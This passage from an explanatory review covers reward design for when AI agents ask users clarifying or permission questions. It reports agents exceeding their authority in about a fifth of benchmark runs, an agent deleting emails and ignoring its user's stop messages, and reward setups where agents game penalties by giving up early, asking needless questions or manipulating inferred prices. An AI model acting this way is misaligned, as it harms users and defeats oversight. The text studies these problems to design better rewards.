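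The cost model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* goes some way toward this by charging for different burdens separately. Its total cost is

Σ (w_i C_i + c_i N_i^S + κ_i N_i^Q) + η N^H.

For each task i, C_i is the time to finish it, N_i^S is the number of searches the agent makes and N_i^Q is the number of questions it sends. The weights w_i, c_i and κ_i are the penalties for each unit of delay, each search and each interruption. N^H is the total number of answers people give, and η is the penalty per answer for their time. If the agent withdraws a question before anyone answers it, it incurs the penalty for the interruption but not for the answer.

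Because η is the same for every answer, the agent's reward falls by the same amount whether the user says "yes" or runs a test and reports the result. To discourage the agent from passing work to the user, η would have to depend on what the agent asked the user to do.

One way to estimate the user's effort would be to have a second agent carry out the request. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared how people and an agent used programs in a text terminal on 84 tasks. Tasks that took people longer also tended to require more reasoning from the agent (rank correlation 0.62, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.20 to 0.75). The second agent's effort would therefore be a rough guide to the user's. If both agents had the same tools and access, the second agent's success would also show that the first could have done the work.

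### When the user should do some of the work

A reward that simply minimised the user's effort would discourage some useful collaboration. In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an agent led a task and called on its user as one of its tools when needed. The agent worked from a profile of the person's skills, knowledge and authority to make decisions. In the comparison condition, people led the work and asked the agent for help, with the same model and time limit. Each of the 32 participants tried both arrangements, half of them planning trips and half outlining stories.

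When the agent led, travel plan accuracy rose from 72.7% to 86.7%, and the story quality score rose from 58.6 to 68.4. Human raters also preferred the stories written this way. People reported about 20% less mental effort in story writing. Their workload in travel planning was also smaller, but that difference could have been due to chance.

These agents gave their users work but didn't shift effort in the sense used here. They asked for preferences, ideas and permission, which only the user could give, and took over the planning and tracking that people had done in the comparison condition. One participant said the agent "did the dirty work". The agents followed instructions and Tang and colleagues didn't train them, so the result shows that this division of labour can work but doesn't show that a reward would produce it. The tasks lasted only 15 minutes, and some participants felt "carried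 along" by the agent's strong guidance.

Extra effort can also help users keep control of decisions that an agent would otherwise make for them. The Google DeepMind study tested Sidecar, a second assistant that reads the working agent's reasoning and output and lists decisions the user never specified, such as the formula for the number of dishes at a shared meal. Sidecar also suggests ideas to explore, but it can't change the agent's work. Users can ask it questions or ignore it.

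Participants made a small web application or a set of video clips, once with Sidecar and once without. With it, they spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs instead of 35%, and their median rating of how involved they felt rose from 3.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Their rating of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5. Sidecar would therefore fail on most measures of burden, but six of the 16 participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, early enough to change course. One of them said that without Sidecar, they hadn't understood what the agent was building until they saw the finished interface.

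Some of the added effort was wasted. Participants had trouble relating suggestions to the agent's work, especially when the suggestions looked several steps ahead, and one described being caught in a loop of thinking about the next step and then the one after it. The study measured people's experience and behaviour, but not whether their applications or videos were better. Five participants said they engaged partly because of the novelty.

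Other interviews suggest why people may want to see these decisions despite the effort. In *Atlas* (2026), every researcher interviewed said they delegated more to an agent when they could see that its decisions were relevant, and less when they couldn't. A programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) worried that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. Others in that study had deliberately reduced their involvement in work they considered unimportant, which freed time for other things. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that models scored relatively low on preserving users' own planning and autonomy, though its researchers want to check some of the scoring before attributing the low scores to the models.

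A developer could therefore penalise requests for work that the agent can do itself, without penalising questions about the user's preferences and permissions. Replaying a task with a second agent would identify many of the requests to penalise, but it wouldn't show who should make a decision that either the user or the agent could make. One participant in the Sidecar study, a designer who didn't code, wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font, but had no interest in reviewing its choice of algorithm.

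## What happens when every question or turn has a fixed price?

Developers often subtract the same amount from the reward for every question or turn, because the work each request gives the user is hard to measure. The agent then does best by asking only when it expects the answer to raise its score by more than this penalty. This works reasonably well for questions about what the user wants, as long as the penalty suits the user. It can be dangerous for questions that ask permission, because their main benefit is to prevent harm, which the score may leave out.

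### Hanging up on the caller

Researchers first met this problem in spoken dialogue systems, which let people look up information or make bookings by talking to a computer, often over the telephone. In the 1990s, these systems frequently misheard callers. Checking what the caller had said made mistakes less likely but also made the call longer.

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert treated the choice of dialogue strategy as an optimisation problem in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). The designer writes an objective function covering what matters for the application, and a learning algorithm looks for the strategy that scores best. This can go wrong if the penalty for missing information is too small. Suppose a system needs a day and a month from the caller, and loses 1 point for each thing it says and w points for each missing item. If it asks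 for the date, understands the reply and then says goodbye, it loses 2 points. If it says goodbye at once, it loses 1 + 2w points. When w is below one half, the best strategy is therefore to end the call without asking for the date.

In Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's simulations, the system could open a dialogue by saying "goodbye". Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000) say in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* that they ruled this out in their own system, NJFun, which told callers about things to do in New Jersey.

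NJFun had to get the type of activity, the place and the time of day from each caller. In each of 42 situations, it could choose between two moves. For example, it could ask an open or a narrow question in some situations, and confirm what it had heard or move on in others. That makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. During training, it chose at random while 54 AT&T employees held 311 conversations with it. It earned +1 if it searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's task, and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues used these conversations to estimate where each move was likely to lead, then calculated the best policy.

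The reward depended only on success, so confirming carried no penalty. Even so, the learned policy confirmed mainly when the speech recogniser was unsure, possibly because the recogniser could also mishear the caller's "yes" or "no", so a needless confirmation could do harm. The designers had also kept the calls short by letting the system ask for each item at most twice.

When 21 other employees tried the learned policy, the completion rate was 64%, compared with 52% during training. The difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Callers' ratings didn't improve. Their average willingness to use the system regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 on a five-point scale, which could be chance. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four of the six tasks, when callers had some practice. It fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, which could also be chance. Singh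 and colleagues suspect that the policy suited experienced callers slightly better.

### Twenty points for success, one off for each turn

Later researchers commonly gave a dialogue system 20 points for success and subtracted one for each turn. Each turn therefore offsets a gain of five percentage points in the chance of success. This is equivalent to the 0.05 penalty in the billing example, where only the question that raised the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.90 was worth asking.

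The same reward can favour giving up early. A success after 24 turns scores 20 − 24 = −4, while a failure after three turns scores −3. If an agent has used three turns and needs another 21 to succeed, it scores better by ending the conversation, even if the user would gladly have continued.

The turns already taken don't affect whether the agent should continue. It should continue only if 20 times its chance of success is greater than the number of turns it still expects to need. With a 30% chance of success, it should give up if it expects to need more than six turns.

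Giving up is sometimes right, since a caller with a hopeless request is better off finding out early. But here the same 20-point reward for success sets the threshold for giving up on every request and for every caller. A designer can make the agent more persistent by also penalising failure. If conversations end after 25 turns, the slowest success scores −5. Taking a further 5 points off for failure lowers the quickest failure to −6, so every success scores higher than every failure. An agent with a 30% chance of success would then continue if it expected to need up to 7.5 turns, instead of six.

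The agent can act on this incentive only if it can end the conversation. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, give the system a "bye" move and hand-written rules that restrict which moves it can make at each point. They switch these rules off in two of their six test environments. In another, the simulated users are "unfriendly" and volunteer hardly any information. The same request tends to take more turns with such users, so a fixed penalty per turn gives an agent more reason to give up on people who need more help explaining what they want.

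### Letting users' ratings set the price

Instead of picking a number like 20, a developer can try to work out from users' ratings how much a turn matters to them. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to do this for spoken dialogue systems. They define performance as

a·N(κ) − Σ w_i·N(c_i).

Here κ (kappa) measures how often the system and the caller exchanged the right information. It is 0 if they did no better than chance and 1 if they made no mistakes. Each c_i is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs (attempts to sort out a misunderstanding). N puts these quantities on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A linear regression finds the weights a and w_i that best predict users' satisfaction ratings.

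Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data from 16 users of two train timetable systems. One system checks everything it hears, so it understands more than the other system (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but needs more utterances per call (49.5 against 27.8). Its users are also less satisfied, with an average rating of 2 against 3.5. The regression gives κ a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. In the original units, going from chance to perfect understanding offsets about 18 repair utterances.

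The regression gives the total number of utterances no weight of its own, because the long calls in the data are also the ones with many repairs. This does no harm when the formula only evaluates finished systems. But if the formula were used as a training reward, an agent could learn to hold very long calls without any repairs, and the formula would predict satisfied users even though no user had rated such a call. Walker and colleagues advise caution about applying weights from one system or task to another.

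Once a developer has the weights, the formula predicts satisfaction without further ratings, so it can serve as a reward. Walker and others had earlier used a learned reward to train a system for reading email over the telephone, according to Singh and colleagues, who planned to investigate such rewards themselves. According to the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, PARADISE remains a common baseline, but developers use it much less in practice because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

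Users can also rate the agent while it learns. Riou, Jabaian and colleagues (2021), in *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning of Semantic Parser*, trained a system for a neuroscience experiment in which people in a brain scanner discuss a picture with a robot. Users scored each response, and the researchers added that score to a more conventional reward. After a few hundred training conversations, the system did better than a hand-written one. But the people training it struggled to respond consistently, so a reward based on ratings may shift during training.

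The same system also has to decide when to ask users to check its understanding of a sentence. For this decision, Riou and colleagues base the penalty on the user's effort instead of fixing it. Skipping the check counts as no effort. A yes-or-no check counts as 1 if the system understood the whole sentence. If it didn't, the check counts as 1 plus the number of items the user then has to confirm one by one. Sun and colleagues' graded penalties also increase with the amount of work a question gives the user.

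### Giving the model its prices

A developer who trains an agent with one price has to retrain it to change the price. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this by including the prices in the model's input. They call the result a Steerable Grounding Policy (SGP), where "grounding" means making sure that the user and the assistant understand each other.

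The assistant receives a question that may have several meanings, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. It can guess one meaning and answer, give an answer for each meaning, or ask which one the user has in mind. Its reward is

accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer).

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the user's final answer shares with the correct one. Each clarifying question carries a penalty of α points, so the assistant should ask one only when it would raise expected accuracy by more than α. Each extra word carries a penalty of β points, so the assistant should use m extra words to cover several meanings only when this would raise accuracy by more than β × m.

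Berant and colleagues include a worked example in the model's instructions. A user asks when the first Harry Potter came out in the United States, which could mean the book or the film. Guessing has an expected accuracy of 50 and takes one word. Asking which one the user means raises the accuracy to 100, and the answer is still one word. Giving both dates also has an accuracy of 100 but takes about 15 words. The table applies these estimates to three pairs of prices. The third pair is not from the instructions and is included to show when guessing is best.

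| Price per question | Price per word | Guess | Ask, then answer | Give both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 89.9 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 49.0 | 98.9 | 85.0 |
| 60 | 5 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |

A high penalty per word might suit a user who is listening while driving, and a high penalty per question might suit one who dislikes long exchanges. If a single penalty covered both words and questions, the assistant couldn't tell these users apart.

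### How the assistant learns to use them

Berant and colleagues mainly used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to play both the user and the assistant. They trained only the assistant. For each conversation, the training software picks one meaning of an ambiguous question and reveals it only to the simulated user. The user sends the question to the assistant, answers a clarifying question if the assistant asks one, and then forms a final answer using only what the assistant has told it.

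The training method, Reinforced Self-Training, has the assistant imitate its own best conversations. Each round has four steps:

1. The assistant holds 192 conversations about each question, with prices chosen at random. A clarifying question costs 0, 2 or 20 points, and a word costs 0.1, 0.7 or 5.
2. The researchers discard conversations with very inaccurate final answers, and those in which the user ignored what the assistant had told it.
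3. For each question and pair of prices, they compare four plans: giving one answer or several, with or without a clarifying question first. They choose the plan with the highest average reward across all the meanings.
4. For each meaning, they take the highest-scoring conversation that followed this plan and train the assistant on its own side of it.

They ran three rounds, each starting with the improved assistant from the one before.

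Averaging across meanings prevents the assistant from learning to rely on lucky guesses. If it guesses that the user means the men's team and happens to be right, that conversation earns more than one with a clarifying question. The average also includes the conversations where the user means the women's team and the guess fails. Without averaging, the reward on one set of ambiguous questions after a single round was −11.54 instead of 2.03. On a second set, about financial documents, averaging changed the reward by only about one point.

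When a reward includes fixed penalties, an assistant can also score higher while being less accurate. When Berant and colleagues trained the assistant to choose its moves but not to word its questions and answers, its reward on the first set of ambiguous questions was 4.46 after one round, compared with 2.03 for the normal method. But its accuracy was 6.82, against 17.26 for the normal method. It used fewer words and questions, and the penalties it avoided more than made up for its wrong answers.

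### Did the assistant follow the prices?

The table gives the results for questions about financial documents, averaged over all prices. The assistant could see the document but the user couldn't.

| Policy | Ambiguous: accuracy | Ambiguous: reward | Ambiguous: asked | Clear: accuracy | Clear: reward | Clear: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 52.25 | 42.44 | 0% | 71.52 | 56.91 | 0% |
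| Always ask, then answer | 62.70 | 45.48 | 100% | 68.85 | 46.90 | 100% |
| Untrained, told the prices | 55.28 | 11.46 | 18.0% | 69.51 | 42.44 | 4.8% |
| Untrained, told to reason about the prices | 50.04 | 33.00 | 16.5% | 68.43 | 52.07 | 4.9% |
| SGP | 65.73 | 54.32 | 42.9% | 79.52 | 65.70 | 20.6% |

Always asking raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions by about 10 points, so a clarifying question was worth asking, on average, at a price of 0 or 2 but not at 20. On the clear questions, asking lowered accuracy slightly and incurred an average penalty of 7.3 points. SGP had the highest accuracy and reward on both kinds of question, though it still asked for clarification on about a fifth of the clear ones. It probably did so in some cases because asking was free.

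The gains were smaller on general-knowledge questions, where the assistant had to rely on its memory. On the ambiguous ones, SGP had an accuracy of 19.94 and a reward of 6.63, compared with 14.33 and 1.32 for the untrained model answering directly. Better decisions about when to ask explain only part of this gain. Berant and colleagues also trained a version only on direct answers, which mostly taught it a better format, and it had a reward of 3.64 on the ambiguous questions. On the clear questions, that version scored 30.99 and SGP scored 31.36, so learning to use the prices added almost nothing there.

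SGP did respond to the prices. The next table shows how often three models asked a clarifying question on the general-knowledge set as the price rose. The two Gemini models were given an explanation of the reward but no special training.

| Model | Price of 0 | Price of 2 | Price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGP | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

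Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often when the penalty for asking was highest as when there was no penalty. Gemini 3 Flash asked less as the penalty rose, but it gave several answers so often that its reward on ambiguous questions was −19.93, despite an accuracy of 30.55. Newer models may follow stated penalties better, but a developer can't assume that telling a model the penalty is enough.

SGP was less precise on individual questions than its averages suggest. Berant and colleagues identified the cases where raising the price from 0 to 20 changed whether the best plan included a clarifying question. SGP made the right change in 45% of these cases on the general-knowledge set and 62% on the financial one. It had learned to ask less as the price rose, but it was much less reliable at choosing which questions to drop.

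Berant and colleagues allowed only one clarifying question per conversation because most of their ambiguous questions had a single unclear point, so the experiment can't show how a price affects a series of questions. In a series, comparing each question's own gain with its price can lead to the wrong decision. In the earlier four-jacket example, the first question gains only 0.25, so it doesn't seem worth asking if questions are priced at 0.30 each. But two questions together gain 0.75 for 0.60, so the agent should ask both.

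### One price for different users

SGP does not specify who sets the price. Berant and colleagues treat the price as given and suggest that future systems could infer it from users' preferences or feedback. Until then, the developer, an employer who provides the agent, or the user has to set it.

A single price for all users will be wrong for many of them. Suppose success is worth 1, and the burden of answering a question is 0.05 for half the users and 0.40 for the other half, who are in meetings. The developer sets the price at the average, 0.225. If the question raises the chance of success by 0.30, the agent asks everyone. Each user in the first half gains 0.25 and each user in the second half loses 0.10, so the average gain is 0.075. An agent that knew each user's burden would ask only the first half, and the average gain across all users would be 0.125. If the question raised the chance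 of success by only 0.10, the agent using the average price would ask nobody, although half the users would gain 0.05 from being asked.

For some people, the right penalty for a question may even be negative. Singh and colleagues mention that some users like systems that confirm often, even unnecessarily, because it reassures them that the system understands. The burden on the same person can also change during the day, or between a question about a date format and one that requires a search through old emails. A fixed penalty wouldn't reflect these differences even if it matched the average burden exactly. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with a fixed penalty for each submitted answer, tuning its size didn't improve the trade-off between burden and success.

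Letting users choose seems the best of these options, but few people could say how many percentage points of success a question is worth to them. A developer could offer a few settings, such as "ask freely" and "ask only if you must", each with its own price. SGP would suit this because its behaviour also changed smoothly at prices it hadn't seen in training.

Inferring the price from the conversation would save users from having to choose it, but the agent could then manipulate it. If the inferred price counts in the agent's reward, the agent gains by making the user seem patient, perhaps by starting with questions that are pleasant to answer.

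### Why permission is different

A clarifying question helps the agent do what the user wants. An agent asks a permission question to find out whether it may do something the user hasn't authorised, and this can lower its score even when there is no penalty for asking.

Suppose the agent needs disk space to finish the billing job and could get it by deleting a folder of old database backups. There is a 98% chance that the user would agree. If the user refuses, the job stays unfinished. When the score depends only on whether the job is finished, deleting the folder without asking earns 1 and asking first earns 0.98 on average, so the agent does best by never asking, even without a penalty for questions. A fixed penalty of 0.05 per question lowers the average for asking to 0.93.

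Current agents often exceed their authority, even when they complete the task. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions. In one task, the agent may read a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post there from the user's account. The software didn't block the forbidden acts, and every task could be completed without them. A simulated user was always available and refused any forbidden act that the agent proposed.

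Zhang and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers built the tasks around situations that had led agents to overstep before. Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed its task, 1,209 also included a forbidden act, and all 1,209 would have earned full reward if the reward depended only on success.

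Agents exceeded their authority less often when they consulted the user before finishing. They did so in 14.0% of runs with a consultation, compared with 21.6% of runs without one. Agents consulted the user in 31.8% of all runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. It doesn't prove that asking prevented the forbidden acts, since an agent might ask in the kinds of task where it was less likely to overstep anyway. Some agents overstepped even after consulting the user, perhaps because they had asked about something else.

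If asking did cause the whole difference, it would take about 13 consultations to prevent one forbidden act. With a penalty of 0.05 each, they would be worthwhile if the damage from a forbidden act exceeded about two thirds of the value of a completed task. Deleting files would easily do that much damage, but an unrequested reaction on a web page probably would not.

### Putting harm into the rule

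To make an agent weigh such differences, the reward has to include the harm. Let q be the chance that the user would object, H the harm if the agent goes ahead against the user's wishes, and c the price of asking. A completed job is worth 1. Then

- acting without asking is worth 1 − qH, and
- asking first is worth 1 − q − c.

Asking is better when the harm H is greater than 1 + c/q, where c is the price of asking and q is the chance of an objection. With a price of 0.05 and a 2% chance of an objection, H has to exceed 3.5.

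| Harm if the user would have objected | Act without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 3.5 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

Whether the agent should ask depends much more on whether the act can be undone than on the price of a question. If the agent only moves the folder to a bin, and the user can restore it in a minute, the harm is far below 3.5 and the agent should go ahead. If it destroys the only copy of a year's records, the harm might be 50 or more, and asking is clearly better.

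Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that current agents don't reliably make this distinction. In 91 pairs of tasks, the forbidden act caused direct harm to safety or privacy in one version but not the other. Agents committed it in 17.9% of runs where it caused such harm and 20.8% of runs where it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Only one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was significantly more careful when harm was at stake.

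Even when the reward includes the harm, the agent has to estimate q, and it may be overconfident. Suppose it puts the chance of an objection at 0.1% when it is really 2%, and the harm is 50. By its own estimate, acting is worth 0.950 and asking 0.949, so it deletes the folder. The true value of acting is zero. This error wouldn't matter if questions had no price (c = 0), because asking would then be better whenever the harm exceeds 1, however small the agent's estimate of q.

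Group-relative training makes the price even more dangerous, because dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each task removes the effect of the harm's size. Suppose the agent asks in half its attempts at each task and acts at once in the other half. In the 98% of tasks where the user would agree, acting earns 1 and asking earns 0.95, and the division gives each attempt that acted a weight of +1 and each that asked −1. In the other 2%, the weights are reversed, but they are the same size whether the harm is 5 or 50. Training therefore pushes the agent towards acting in 98 tasks out of 100, however severe the harm in the other two.

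Removing the price fixes this as well. Asking and acting then earn the same reward when the user would agree, so the agent learns only from the 2% of tasks in which asking was better. A developer could also stop dividing by the standard deviation, or include many more tasks in which the user objects. But exempting permission questions from the price is simpler, and it works even if the developer misjudges the size of the harm, as long as the harm is greater than 1.

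### When permission is free

If asking permission carries no penalty, an agent might ask just to put off work that could lose points, as with Composer's clarifying questions. It could also ask so often that users stop reading the requests. Zhang and colleagues note that their simulated user, who considers every request, doesn't capture this confirmation fatigue.

User fatigue can remove most of the benefit of asking permission. In the example with a harm of 50, asking an attentive user a free permission question is worth 0.98 more than acting at once. If the user approves requests almost automatically and catches only one unwanted deletion in ten, the question is worth only about 0.10 more. Every unnecessary request also makes the next important one a little less useful, and the price of a single question doesn't include that effect.

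The exemption should therefore cover only a short list of actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending messages, spending money or publishing something. The developer should write the list, because an agent that decides what needs permission could label any question a permission question and avoid the price. If one job involves several of these actions, the agent could ask about them together.

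The developer can also have the software block acts on the list until the user approves them. The agent then can't skip the question because of a badly chosen price, a poor estimate or a forgotten instruction. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, describes what seems to be an example of the last problem. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the agent condensed its context to make room. The agent began deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

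## Can an agent be rewarded for what its questions reveal?

A fixed penalty per question discourages every question, whether or not the answer is useful. Developers can instead add to the reward when a question reveals useful information. This gives the agent a reason to choose its questions well, but it may also give it a reason to ask more of them. Which effect is stronger depends on how the developer measures usefulness.

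### Paying for every new detail

A crude measure of what a question reveals is whether the agent asked about something new. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated user together with a system that helps people find things such as hotels. The conversations involved 39 slots, or kinds of detail, such as a hotel's area.

The study compared two rewards. One depended on whether the whole conversation succeeded, with a small penalty for each turn. The other scored each turn separately. A turn earned a positive reward if the system asked for a detail it hadn't asked for before, successfully offered something like a hotel, or correctly answered all the user's questions about it. Any other turn earned a negative reward.

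Scoring turns this way rewards needless questions. Suppose each good turn earns 1 (Tseng and colleagues tuned the values between −5 and 5), and the area and price range are enough to find the right hotel. A system that asks for these two details and then offers the hotel earns 3. If it also asks about parking, internet access, the number of stars and the length of the stay, it earns 7. The training method adjusts each turn using only that turn's reward, so it doesn't encourage the system to offer the hotel sooner. The simulated user is also rewarded for answering correctly, so its training doesn't encourage it to object to the extra questions.

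In a hotel search, the system eventually runs out of slots to ask about, and asking about the same one twice earns nothing. The billing request has no fixed list of slots, so an agent could always find another detail to ask about, such as the wording of a comment.

Scoring each turn helped the system succeed. When the system and the simulated user both learned, 73.0% of simulated conversations succeeded, compared with 71.6% under the reward for overall success. When only the system learned, the two rewards performed about equally. On recorded conversations from the test set, the success rate was 73.5% with scoring for each turn and 69.4% with the reward for overall success. None of these figures show whether the system asked more than it needed to, and extra questions can't make recorded conversations longer.

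### Measuring how much a reply helps

CIGAsk, the method Li and colleagues tested on questions about financial tables, rewards a question according to how much the reply helps predict the right answer. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. If the agent asks which period the user means, the user says 2019 and the agent finds the right figure. An untrained model instead asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total.

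To score a reply, CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the language model, which stays the same while the agent learns. The information gain from question t is

IG_t = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply).

Here y* is the right answer and P is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. A gain of one nat means that the reply multiplied this probability by about 2.7. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats and multiply it by 0.3, so the reward for a question ranges from −0.15 to 0.6. If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39 nats, and the reward is about 0.42. The agent also receives a separate reward between 0 and 1 for its final answer, depending on how many words it shares with the right one.

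The formula removes the reply but keeps the question, so the agent can't earn anything by writing the answer into its question. "Do you mean 2019?" already makes the 2019 figure more likely, so a "yes" probably earns less than the reply to "Which year?" The right answer also stays the same throughout the conversation, so the agent gains nothing by steering the user toward an easier request.

Li and colleagues freeze the scoring model so that the same reply earns the same reward throughout training. When they instead scored replies with the current version of the agent, the final F1 score (the overlap with the right answer) was 0.607 rather than 0.795, and the agent asked for clarification on 23% of the ambiguous requests rather than 87%.

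The gain also depends on the user answering accurately. In one check, a small user simulator (3 billion parameters) gave a reply that matched the user's intent for only one of eight ambiguous requests. An agent trained with this simulator asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests.

### A bonus for asking at the right time

Information gain can only score questions the agent asks, so CIGAsk adds a bonus or penalty at the end of the conversation, based on dataset labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear.

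| Request | Agent asked at least once | Agent asked nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The agent doesn't know the label, so it has to estimate the probability p that the request is ambiguous. Asking earns an average of 0.6p − 0.3 from this part of the reward, and staying silent earns −0.3p. Asking is therefore better when p is above one third. If silence on a clear request earned +0.3, the threshold would be one half, so leaving out that bonus encourages the agent to ask when in doubt. (Group-relative training can undo this. If all the answers in a group are equally good, dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold back to one half.)

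Li and colleagues trained models for up to 300 steps, with five attempts per request and up to three questions per attempt. The table shows what happened when they removed parts of the reward for the 7-billion-parameter model. In PACIFIC, the dataset of financial questions, 16% of requests are ambiguous. The last column, calculated from that figure, shows how many of the conversations in which the model asked a question concerned a clear request.

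| Reward | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Share of questioned requests that were clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 53% |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 53% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68% |

Out of 1,000 requests, 160 would be ambiguous and 840 clear. The full version would ask questions on 140 of the ambiguous requests and 218 of the clear ones. This is far more selective than always asking, but about six in ten of the interruptions would be unnecessary according to the labels. Some of those questions may have helped anyway, since the labels reflect what the people who made the dataset considered ambiguous.

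Adding information gain to the bonus improved the agent's answers but also raised the share of clear requests it asked about from 16.7% to 26.0%. Per 1,000 requests, the agent would question about 18 more users with ambiguous requests and 78 more with clear ones.

These figures come from a single training run for each version. Changing the size of the bonus from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered F1 to about 0.70, a bigger drop than removing information gain caused. The evidence for information gain is stronger for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. With the bonus but no information gain, that model learned to ask about as often, but its answers after asking were almost always wrong. With information gain, those answers had an F1 of 0.633.

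The same method produced far fewer needless questions on a different base model. Gemma 2 9B, the model used for SGP, asked a question in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. At the same 16% rate of ambiguity, about one in six of its questions would go to a user whose request was clear. This reward therefore doesn't always lead to a high rate of needless questions, though it's unclear why the models differed so much.

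### What happens after the first question

The penalty for asking about a clear request is 0.3 whether the agent asks one question or three. After the first, each additional question adds no penalty and can still earn a reward for information gain.

In the billing example, the three questions raised the chance of success from 60% to 90%, then 92%, then 92.5%. If the frozen model's probabilities matched these, the questions would earn 0.122, 0.007 and 0.002. The question about old invoices is by far the most useful and would rightly earn the most, but the questions about the date format and the function name would still earn a little. Without a penalty for taking the user's time, the agent would earn the most by asking all three.

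During training, however, CIGAsk weights each question by how its reward compares with those of the other questions in the same group of attempts. If the group contained just these three questions, their weights would be about +1.4, −0.7 and −0.8. Training would discourage the two needless questions even though both earned a positive reward.

In effect, a question must beat the average gain in its group to be encouraged. This works well when a group contains one good question and several poor ones, but the average doesn't account for the user's time. If every question in a group is valuable, training discourages those that are slightly less valuable than the rest. If they are all useless, it encourages the least useless ones.

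This also explains why, without the bonus, information gain did little to make the agent ask more often. The weights within a group add up to zero, so they favour some questions over others without favouring questions in general. If only one attempt in the group contains a question, that question's score equals the average and its weight is zero, however useful it was.

### Can an agent earn more by splitting a question?

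Suppose the agent needs three details, which together would raise the frozen model's probability of the right answer from 5% to 90%. The agent could ask for all three in one question or ask three separate questions. The table shows the reward for each of these four questions, and their weights if they were the only ones in a group.

| Question | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in nats | Reward | Weight in training |
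|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three details | 5% | 90% | 2.89, limited to 2.00 | 0.60 | +1.6 |
| First detail | 5% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.21 | −1.1 |
| Second detail | 10% | 30% | 1.10 | 0.33 | −0.3 |
| Third detail | 30% | 90% | 1.10 | 0.33 | −0.3 |

Without the limit of 2 nats, the total gain would be the same whether the questions were combined or separate. With it, the combined question earns 0.60 and the separate ones earn 0.87, so splitting increases the reward by almost half. But the combined question does better in the comparison within the group, because each separate question has a smaller gain.

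The limits also let an agent gain reward from confusion. If one reply misleads the frozen model by 2 nats and the next corrects it, the agent loses 0.15 and then gains 0.60, although it has no more information than at the start. A truthful user would seldom give a misleading reply, but a vague question might produce one.

Even without limits, the gains add up to the same total only under a further condition. Let L be the log-probability of the right answer, and let D_t be the amount by which question t changes L before anyone answers it. The total is then

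Σ IG_t = L_end − L_start − Σ D_t.

The total does not depend on how the agent divides its questions if the conversation ends with the same L and the questions don't change L until the user replies. Suppose instead that each question, before its reply, halves the probability of the right answer, for example because an answer now seems premature. D_t is then −0.69, and each question adds 0.69 nats to the total, worth about 0.21 in reward, whatever the user says. A developer could check for this by measuring L before and after adding each question without its reply.

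In CIGAsk's training, the agent had little chance to learn to combine questions, because it was instructed to ask one question at a time and the simulated user was instructed to answer only one point at a time. A real user might prefer to answer all three points in one message.

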